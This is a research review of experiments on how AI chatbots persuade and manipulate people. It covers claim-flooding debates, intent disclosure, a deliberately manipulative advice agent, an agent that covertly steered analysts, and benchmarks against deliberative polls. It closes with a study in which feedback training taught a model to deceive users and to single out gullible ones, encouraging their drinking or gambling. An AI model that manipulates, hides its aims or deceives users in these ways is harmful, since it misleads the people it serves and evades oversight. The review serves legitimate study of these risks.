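The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

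The claim that AI is "better than expert humans" comes from subtracting one persuasive effect from another. If the canvassers move people 6.9 points and the AI moves them about 13, the AI's effect is about six points larger, but that difference doesn't show how the AI persuaded them. A debater could also produce a larger effect by lying. The AI models differed greatly in accuracy. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less, and the AI's average lead over the debaters combines both kinds.

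The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In an extra condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. So the AI was more persuasive largely because it could deliver more text, and therefore more claims.

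In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase from professional canvassers. The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves, but participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all 14 questionnaire items, including pressing them towards bigger commitments and making them expect to regret not giving. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, the transcripts are better evidence of which tactics the AI used than participants' ratings are.

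### More reasons, or more than anyone can check

Researchers mostly agree that chatbots persuade people about politics by making many claims, but there are two very different ways to interpret this. Stafford takes the optimistic view. He attributes most of the effect to evidence and argument, and sees the weak results for psychological techniques as good news about human rationality. If he is right, a large effect mostly means that people had not heard many of the arguments before, and the persuasion is rational as long as the evidence is sound.

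The Decoder gives the other view in its headline, *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*. Thirty-seven claims in a typical 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spends typing. Nobody can check claims at that rate, and a listener who can't check them may be impressed by their number. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people sometimes treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. A chatbot that relied on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation.

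Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence fits the optimistic view. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by only about half as much. But inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost unrelated to whether listeners thought it had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). People who felt they had learned a lot may well have been misinformed, and most of them could not tell.

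The AI's lead was bigger among people who knew less about the issue. Both views predict this, since such people have more to learn and are less able to notice an error. Durability doesn't settle the matter either. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, and months later the AI had kept 14% of its effect, compared with 5% for human persuaders. But the estimate for the humans was so uncertain that they could have kept as much as a quarter of theirs.

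Slowing the AI down reduced both the number of reasons and the pressure of keeping up with them, so it did not separate the two explanations. A better experiment would give everyone the same 37 claims. Half would receive them at the AI's normal speed, and the other half would have a day to read them and a search engine to check them. If the second group moved about as far, speed did not persuade people, and they would probably endorse their new opinion on reflection. If the effect mostly vanished, it had depended on people not being able to check the claims.

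Researchers could also vary how much evidence the claims contain while keeping the number of claims the same. The shopkeeper should have changed her view much less if her four reports on shop takings had all come from one consultancy. Suppose one chatbot gives twelve independent pieces of evidence and another gives three pieces reworded into twelve. Listeners who weigh reasons should change their views more after hearing the first chatbot, while those who only count claims would change them equally after hearing either. A third experiment could fix the number of claims and randomly vary how many are false, which would directly measure how much falsehood adds to or subtracts from the effect. A listener can also weigh each reason properly and still hear only one side, so it would help to know where the same people end up after hearing both, as participants in a deliberative poll do.

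### Outside the laboratory

The effects in these experiments are probably larger than a campaign could achieve. Participants were paid and had agreed to talk. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages. The experiments also measured stated intentions. About one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents changed how they said they would vote, but Rand warns in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

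The effects of persuasion also fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment measured real behaviour, though with only £1 at stake. When its participants received another £1 to divide about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

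Perhaps many conversations could sustain or build up an effect that one conversation can't. Kalla's eight-week field experiment is the closest test of this. Its stealth chatbot, which came closer to manipulation on the hidden-influence account, had only about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. But the chatbot argued its case only when the policy came up, so people may have heard much less of its argument than they would in a laboratory.

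## Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Some influence depends on the target not knowing its purpose. A compliment, for example, works less well on someone who knows that the flatterer wants a loan. If chatbots persuade people in this way, telling people the purpose should shrink the effect. Researchers test this through intent disclosure, which means telling participants that the AI has instructions to change their minds, and in which direction. They can do this without altering the chatbot, so a difference in the results comes from what participants know about it.

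### An AI label and a statement of intent

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults each talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions, taken from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, were to lead with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers chose policies on which that earlier study had found fairly large persuasive effects, so that disclosure would have an effect to reduce.

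One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group saw a card saying they were about to talk with an AI, and a banner that repeated this throughout the conversation. The third group's card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and pointed out that they included an order not to reveal its aim.

| What the researchers disclosed | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
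|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 509 | 12.6 |
| That it was an AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| That it was an AI, its aim and its instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label made almost no difference, and the results rule out an effect of more than about two points in either direction. At least 98% of each group, including the one that saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but in conversations like those in the study, people already know this.

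The statement of intent reduced the shift by 6.8 points, with a plausible range from 4.4 to 9.3. The study had no comparison group that talked about something unrelated, so some of the shift may be ordinary drift. If so, disclosure may have removed somewhat more than half of the persuasive effect. About a fifth of the people who saw the statement could not recall it afterwards. The researchers estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among those who could.

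### What the drop could mean

People who knew the chatbot's aim were persuaded half as much, but the experiment doesn't show why knowing it reduced the effect, so we can't conclude that concealment produced half of it.

They may have had good reason to discount the arguments. The shopkeeper went from 80% to 20% because each of her four reports halved her odds that a congestion charge would hurt shops. Suppose she reads on a card beforehand that the chatbot has instructions to argue for the charge. She suspects that it has left out cities where takings fell, so she lets each report cut her odds by only a fifth. Her odds end at 4 × 0.8⁴, or about 1.6 to 1, so her belief falls by 18 points to 62%, instead of by 60 points.

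She was right to be cautious if the chatbot picked its four cities out of ten, because without the card it would have misled her with true statements. But if only four cities have ever tried a charge, the card led her to discount good evidence. A researcher who measured only her belief would see the same 42-point drop in both cases.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found little sign that participants also resisted out of irritation at being targeted. Average anger was between 1.7 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. People who had read the statement of intent reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with about 7% in the other groups. This looks more like scrutiny than annoyance. But participants reported their reactions after rating the policy again, so some whose views had moved less may have described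 themselves as more critical to explain it. Others may have changed their minds without admitting it, since people don't like to say a machine persuaded them after a warning that it would try.

An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, and the share was nearly the same in all three groups. The statement of intent therefore mostly weakened the influence of true claims. It is hard to say whether it weakened that influence too much. By the average-belief result, a calibrated listener who knew that the chatbot's side had been chosen at random would not move towards it on average, so even a shift of 6.3 points could be too large.

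Participants who had read the statement agreed more strongly that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, although it had the same instructions as in the other groups and had no information about what they had read. On the hidden-influence account, it was less manipulative towards these people, because its aim was no longer hidden. But they had learned that it was ordered to conceal that aim, which the other participants did not know. Asking people whether a chatbot felt manipulative therefore partly measures what they know about its makers, and they can't report a deception they don't know about.

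### Live labels on manipulative tactics

The British chatbot used few tactics that most people would call manipulative, apart from hiding its purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure against an agent that was manipulative by design. In the study, 488 Americans asked the agent for advice on a subject they were unsure about, and it secretly steered them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

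About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the agent's third reply, DISARM warned participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used one of the tactics. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase that used the tactic and showed the tactic's name, an explanation of how it might be influencing them, and the hidden goal it served.

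People moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting when they saw no labels, and 3.3 points when they did, a reduction of 78%. That is a larger reduction than among the British participants, but the two percentages don't show how much more manipulative one chatbot was than the other, because the models, subjects and warnings all differed. DISARM commented on the agent's replies throughout the conversation, while the British card appeared once, after which only a banner remained.

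Both groups in the DISARM experiment talked to the same manipulative agent, so the experiment shows that the labels protected people from bad advice, but not that they helped people tell bad advice from good. A notice that a chatbot "could be manipulative" might make people dismiss an honest adviser too. Participants who saw the labels trusted the agent's intentions much less (3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 5.0) and rated it as less capable and its advice as less helpful. Those ratings could reflect a fair judgement of this agent or a general loss of trust in anything it wrote.

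People's messages suggest that many were at least thinking about the advice. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from the labelled group by how the writer responded to the agent. In 28% of them, people argued with the content, and in 24% they tried to redirect the agent, for example by asking for other options. Fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. But 40% showed no resistance, and participants who wrote more of these messages tended to move further towards the agent's goal.

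The labels also relied on information that ordinary users will not have. The interface took them from the agent's plan, which set out the tactic to use before each reply. Without the plan, someone would have to infer the tactics from the text. When two of the researchers tried this on 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier agreed with them hardly better than chance. Labels outside the laboratory would often mark honest replies as manipulative, so it is important to know how labels affect people's response to honest advice.

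### Why the conspiracy experiment came out differently

Costello and colleagues told believers in conspiracy theories what the chatbot was trying to do, and it made no detectable difference. Their estimate was consistent with a loss of up to six points, and the British one with a loss as small as 4.4. Because these ranges overlap, part of the contrast may be chance. Taking the two estimates at face value, the loss from disclosure was about five points larger in Britain, with a plausible range from roughly zero to ten. The difference is probably real, but it could be small.

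If the difference between the experiments is real, the subject may explain it. Whether the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge is a matter of fact, and learning that a chatbot wants to debunk your theory does not make the rod less likely. But there are usually arguments against a policy, so a listener who learns that a chatbot is advocating one should allow for what it left out. This is conjecture, because neither experiment varied the subject while keeping the disclosure the same.

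A third experiment fits this idea but is less reassuring. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was again just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. As with most conspiracy theories, there was a right answer, but this time many people followed bad advice. An effect that survives disclosure is therefore not necessarily the result of good reasons, since people may not have used the warning.

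The wording of the disclosures could also explain the contrast. Costello and colleagues told people that the chatbot would try to change their minds, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also quoted its instructions and revealed that it would hide its aim. The British participants all knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even those who saw no card had a strong hint of the chatbot's aim. For those who saw the card, the main new information may have been the instruction to hide that aim, and people who catch someone hiding a motive may wonder what else is hidden. This too is conjecture, because the card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

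The conspiracy believers may also have learned less from the announcement, because a chatbot that begins by explaining why your theory is false has already made its intent clear. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite advertising research in which disclosure added little when the persuasive purpose was obvious.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would have an honest chatbot and a misleading one argue for the same positions, and would tell half of the people talking to each one what it is trying to do. The explanations for the drop predict different results in this experiment.

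| Why disclosure reduces the effect | Honest chatbot | Misleading chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners discount anyone who argues one side | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks about as much |
| Listeners look harder and find the flaws | Effect barely shrinks | Effect shrinks a lot |
| Listeners resent being targeted | Effect shrinks and anger rises | Effect shrinks and anger rises |

A drop after disclosure would be a useful sign of manipulation only if the result looked like the one in the middle row. If both effects shrank by the same amount, the drop would show that listeners had become warier, as they would with any salesman.

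To separate discounting from resentment, the researchers could tell another group that a coin toss decided which side the chatbot would argue. The arguments would be just as one-sided, but nobody would be trying to win these people over for a cause. If the effect shrank as much as before, discounting would explain the drop better than resentment.

The timing of the disclosure matters as well. Someone who learns the chatbot's aim after the conversation, but before giving a second rating, can still decide to trust it less, but can no longer read its claims with suspicion as they arrive. If late disclosure worked as well as early disclosure, that would suggest the warning works by making people trust the source less. If it worked much less well, the warning would help mainly by making people read more closely. Finally, one card could leave out the order to conceal the aim, which would show how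 much of the British result came from learning the aim and how much from learning that somebody wanted it hidden.

### Analysts who followed the coin

People who see a disclosure have a chance to notice that someone is influencing them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied what happens when experts are given honest arguments without such a warning. The paper accompanies Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

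Fifty professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and then recommend extending or ending it. The task involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to count, each with two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent was to make "the best honest case" for its option without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly went against it.

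The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. With no influence from the agent, the figure would be 50%, however popular each option was. For example, if 80% of analysts preferred one option anyway, analysts would agree 80% of the time with agents that favoured it and 20% of the time with agents that favoured the other, which averages to 50%. Analysts picked an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent argued for it than when it argued against it. Among those who had taken a side before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report.

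The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it did not. In the main analysis, this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian account of the study. By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with a threshold, but the earlier choices had shaped the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the coin tosses alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

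There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these figures. KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that Anthropic was testing its own product, that the sample was small, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The researchers also made the agents' preferences stronger than normal. Even so, a 72-point effect is far too large to be due to chance.

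### Measuring whether people noticed

Fifty-two percent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The 15% is easy to overinterpret, because an analyst asked why she chose a statistical method will normally give the statistical reason rather than name the colleague who suggested it, even if she knows where the idea came from. Comparing people's accounts with their behaviour gives better evidence. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language report, the agent had about as much influence on analysts who called the recommendation their own as on those who mostly credited the agent. The analysts' accounts were therefore almost no guide to how much it had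 influenced them.

Awareness of influence can mean knowing that someone is trying to change your mind, knowing which way they want you to go, or knowing that they succeeded, and people often have one without the others. In the British experiment, participants who had seen no disclosure tended to agree that the chatbot was trying to influence them, averaging about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and still moved 12.6 points. The analysts could see that the agent had an opinion, because it argued for it openly, but they did not know that the opinion had been chosen at random or how much difference it had made.

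Because the agent's side was assigned at random, researchers could check this last kind of awareness by asking the analysts, for each choice, whether they would have chosen differently if the agent had argued for the other option. The true answer was yes for about 72% of the choices, unless some analysts deliberately chose against the agent. If the analysts said yes for only 20%, the gap would measure how far they underestimated the agent's influence. The same question would work in any persuasion experiment that assigns the chatbot's side at random.

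### Is a truthful influence that nobody notices manipulation?

The best argument for Obozrevatel's headline, which translates as "AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions", is that a coin toss determined the agent's preference, so that preference contained no information about which option was better. When an expert adviser recommends a method, the listener treats the recommendation itself as evidence because she assumes that the adviser has compared the options. Even if the agent's arguments were all sound, the analysts would have been mistaken about why it was making them. On the hidden-influence account, this is manipulation if the analysts could not easily have found out, and nothing in the study's set-up would have told them. Noggle could also call this manipulation, since the agent induced a false belief about its reasons.

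The case for the opposite answer is that the analysts heard relevant arguments in their own field, in language they understood, and had the data and skill to reject them. Both options were defensible, so nobody ended up with a bad method. TecnoAndroid's article argues that following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence. Forgetting to credit the agent doesn't change this, since most people could not say who first gave them the reasons for most of their opinions. An analyst might also rely on a capable assistant for the good reason that it is usually right.

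Which of the two answers is right depends on how the analysts used the agent. If they weighed its arguments and found them good, the coin toss did them little wrong, because the arguments would have been just as good from anyone. If they adopted its preference because they trusted it to have compared the options, the hidden coin toss deceived them about the comparison they were relying on. Herdağdelen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along", and the 86% is compatible with both. Telling the analysts about the coin toss and letting them revise their choices would help distinguish the two. Those who kept the agent's option could defend it on its merits, although some might keep it only to avoid redoing the work.

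Outside an experiment, there may be no coin toss and nobody with a hidden aim. An agent can favour one method because of its training, make its case honestly, and win over most of the analysts who use it. That is hard to call manipulation, but it can still do damage. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers warn that many teams relying on the same model could arrive at a false consensus, each believing it had reached its conclusion independently. They suggest that agents present the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own.

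## Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

People may change their minds after hearing the strongest case for both sides of a question, and these changes are a useful comparison for those that follow a chatbot conversation. Political scientists have collected such data for decades through deliberative polls. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used those data to judge AI models. It examined whether conversations moved people's views as a good public discussion would have, as well as how far those views moved.

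### What happens in a deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised deliberative polling in the 1980s because he thought ordinary polls mostly record first impressions. One voter among millions has little reason to spend a weekend studying tax policy, a problem that the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* calls "rational ignorance". A deliberative poll gives participants time to study an issue and a reason to do so.

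The organisers draw a random, representative sample of citizens and ask for their opinions. They then send everyone briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss these in small groups with trained moderators. They also put questions to competing experts and politicians, as Fishkin and Luskin explain in *The Academic debate*. At the end they answer the original questions again.

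*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, describes America in One Room, a 2019 poll that brought more than 500 American voters together to deliberate over a long weekend. A control group answered the same questions without deliberating. Participants moderated their views on most of the issues. Democrats and Republicans also came to feel more warmly towards each other, according to *America in One Room*, a summary by NORC, the research organisation that worked on the project.

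Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons for treating deliberative polls as a standard. People who disagree about where opinion ought to go can still agree that the procedure is fair. Participants also learn things, and they change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they accept. If that is right, a deliberative poll gives a rough estimate of how honest argument would move people on a question that no fact-checker can settle, which effect size alone cannot provide.

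### From 65 proposals to one comparison

The comparison uses four American polls, all run by the Stanford lab.

| Poll | Participants | Proposals used | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | 9 | Taxes and benefits |
| Climate and Energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 | Emissions targets and energy sources |
| Democratic Reform, 2022 | 582 | 8 | Voting rules |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 (US only) | 36 | How chatbots should behave |

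Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking to the model. Three-quarters discussed the topic, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The control group mattered because more than half of the proposals were about chatbots, and using a chatbot might in itself change what people think of them.

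The models' only instruction in the discussion group was not to reveal their name or maker. They were not told to persuade, unlike the models in the political experiments of the *Science* study. Participants could start with a ready-made message asking the model to be a discussion partner, and the conversations lasted ten minutes on average. So the experiment measured how much models influence users who ask for help thinking something through.

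For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the original poll. They wanted to see whether the proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations.

An example with invented numbers shows how comparing AI influence with public deliberation differs from measuring the size of a persuasive effect. Suppose a poll covered three transport proposals, and two chatbots discussed the same three with different people.

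| Proposal | Shift in the poll | Shift with chatbot A | Shift with chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Free buses | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| More city-centre parking | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Average | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Both chatbots raised support by 0.2 points on average. If we ignore the signs and average the sizes of the shifts, they tie again, at 0.33. To measure agreement with the poll, write m for a chatbot's shift on a proposal, p for the poll's shift, and m̄ and p̄ for their averages. The correlation is

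r = Σ(m − m̄)(p − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

This is 0.35 ÷ 0.36, or 0.97, for chatbot A and −0.97 for chatbot B. A study that reported only the size of the shifts would have shown no difference between the two chatbots.

However, a high correlation means only that the chatbot and the poll put the proposals in a similar order, from those that gained the most support to those that lost the most. Opinion could still have moved by different amounts, or in opposite directions, on the same proposal. If chatbot A had moved people ten times as far on every proposal, r would still be 0.97. It would also be 0.97 if chatbot A had added a full point to every shift, even though people would then have moved towards more parking (+0.8) when the poll's participants moved against it.

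### What the experiment found

The shifts after the AI conversations were positively associated with the shifts in the polls, both for the American policy proposals (p = 0.02) and for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). Each p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong if there were none. The association also held within groups defined by political party or initial opinion. Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of an association in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

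A p-value does not measure the strength of an association. For 29 unrelated policy proposals and 36 unrelated chatbot proposals, p-values of this size would correspond to correlations of a little over 0.4. This is a rough guide because opinions on similar proposals tend to move together, and a test that allows for this needs a higher correlation to reach the same p-value.

Noise in both sets of data also lowers the measured correlation, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Suppose that repeating the chatbot experiment with new people would produce shifts that correlate at 0.7 with the original ones, and that the same is true of the polls. Then even a model whose influence truly matched deliberation would show a correlation of only about √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7, and an observed correlation of 0.42 would suggest a true correlation of about 0.6.

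The researchers conclude from the control group that talking about the topic produced the agreement. They are probably right, but the control group was a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect there.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. People's ratings before and after differed by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions. These averages are not persuasive effects, because they count movement in either direction and include ordinary drift.

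The six models influenced people in very similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues tested for differences between them on each of the 12 topics and found only one significant difference, on emissions targets, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of two points, two models would have to differ by more than 0.8 points on a proposal for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have missed a model with an unusual influence on one topic.

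Participants did notice differences in the models' manner. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities. How much people liked a model evidently had little to do with the direction in which it shifted their views.

### The chats did not bring people closer together

Opinions moved closer together in the polls and further apart after the AI conversations. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinion on a typical proposal fell by 0.13 points. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the American policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was statistically significant, but its difference from the control group's fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the AI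 conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the standard deviation may have risen because of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that participants in a deliberative poll talk with people who disagree with them, whereas someone talking to a chatbot chooses all the questions. Sycophancy would be a more worrying cause than the choice of questions, which is fairly innocent, but either could raise the standard deviation by the same amount.

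An average shift can therefore match the poll's even when the individual changes are quite different. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the rank order of people's opinions before and after deliberation, to see whether the process changed who agrees with whom or only moved everyone in parallel. Researchers could make the same comparison with the chatbot data.

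### How good is the standard?

Deliberative polls are also open to framing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that ordinary polls can be sensitive to question wording, and deliberation doesn't change the wording. One of the 65 proposals is a wealth tax that would take "a small portion" of rich people's wealth each year, a gentler description than an opponent would choose. Hewitt and colleagues used the same wording as the polls, so some of the agreement could come from people in both studies reconsidering the same slanted phrase. Somebody also has to select the briefing materials and experts, and the researchers admit that nobody can do this from a neutral standpoint.

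Deliberative poll results also go out of date. America in One Room covered immigration in 2019, but Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues where the relevant information had since changed. They expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon. Until then, a model with newer facts about hydrogen fuel might justifiably move people in the opposite direction from the 2021 poll.

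Even when the facts stay the same, it is unclear at what point people's opinions should be taken as the standard. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that the 2019 participants moderated their attitudes in the short run, and includes a question for students about why people later returned to their old views. The benchmark uses opinions at the end of the event, which may be the wrong time if considered opinion is what people still think a year later.

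The comparison also assumes that another random sample would have shifted in roughly the same way. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state this assumption openly in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, their essay about the project. All the participants were American, and the researchers acknowledge that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy.

These problems make the standard noisy, but it is still better than no reference at all. A more basic difficulty is that Hewitt and colleagues checked the fairness of the polls' procedure but not the chatbot's. They call the benchmark procedural because its authority comes from a fair procedure, but they compare the chatbot with the polls only by the opinions people ended up with, so the score measures outcomes.

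Suppose a developer knows that deliberation raised support for a congestion charge, and instructs its chatbot to raise support too by inventing a study in which asthma rates halved. If the lie moves people about as much as deliberation did, the chatbot will score well on a test that compares the two effects. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They recommend also testing whether models increase belief in true information and represent different viewpoints fairly.

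The essay's central claim is that an AI system should influence a user as a deliberative poll on the topic would have influenced that same user. But the researchers could compare only the averages of two different groups of people. A correlation across 65 proposals doesn't show whether any particular user heard a careful summary or a string of falsehoods.

### Reading a high or low score

A high score is some evidence against one kind of manipulation, in which an AI systematically steers users towards positions that informed people tend to move away from. A chatbot that quietly pushed one party's programme would often disagree with the polls, unless deliberation favoured that party. The score is much less informative about flattery, false claims or selective use of facts, because these can move opinion towards the polls' conclusions as well as away from them.

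A low score is a reason to investigate. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a correlation of zero, and especially a negative one, as a cause for concern, but they don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal. Low scores can come from noise, an outdated poll or a chatbot that gave people better information than the briefing materials did. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend examining large differences one proposal at a time, with particular suspicion where the shift would benefit the model's maker. One of the proposals would let chatbots use people's online activity to personalise conversations. If a company's chatbot increased support for that proposal when deliberation had reduced it, investigators would have good reason to read the transcripts, which they would need to determine whether the chatbot had misled anyone.

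Running a human experiment for every new model is expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen models with simulated users and recruit people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. This may be difficult. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested whether five leading models, playing survey respondents, revise their opinions as human deliberators do, and all five failed, mainly on content related to people's identities. This suggests that simulated users would be least reliable on partisan questions, where the human chats and the polls differed most clearly.

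The researchers also warn developers not to train models to do well on the benchmark. Such training would reward a model for any method that brought users to the polls' conclusions, including deception.

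## When a few people are manipulated and the average hardly moves

The comparison with deliberative polls uses averages, as most persuasion experiments do. A chatbot can seriously manipulate a few people while the average hardly moves. Suppose a chatbot arguing for the congestion charge moves 2% of its users by 40 points by playing on fears they confided to it, and the other 98% don't change their views. The persuasive effect is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points.

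Most studies could not detect that. If people's ratings also drift at random with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 20,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 1,000 participants, it can reliably detect only effects of about 3.5 points or more. Even a large enough experiment could not distinguish this chatbot from one that moved everybody by 0.8 points, which would not be worrying. Effects can also cancel out. If a guilt trip moves a tenth of users 20 points towards the charge and annoys another tenth, who move 20 points away from it, the average change is zero.

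### How a model learned to pick out gullible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model could come to behave like this without anyone intending it. Companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, which makes them tempting to train on. The researchers simulated this kind of training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

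When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged people to drink or gamble, and it told customers that a failed booking had gone through. Because not all real users reward bad behaviour, the researchers mixed two kinds of simulated user in a therapy-like setting. The "gameable" users had background notes suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful wishes. The others came across as independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

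Some invented ratings show why training favours this.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

Targeting gives the highest average, but only by a tenth of a point, which a developer watching average satisfaction could easily overlook. The training signal may be much stronger. If the gameable users' ratings were among the highest, their conversations would be 2% of the total but almost a third of the top-rated sixteenth that the chatbot learns to imitate.

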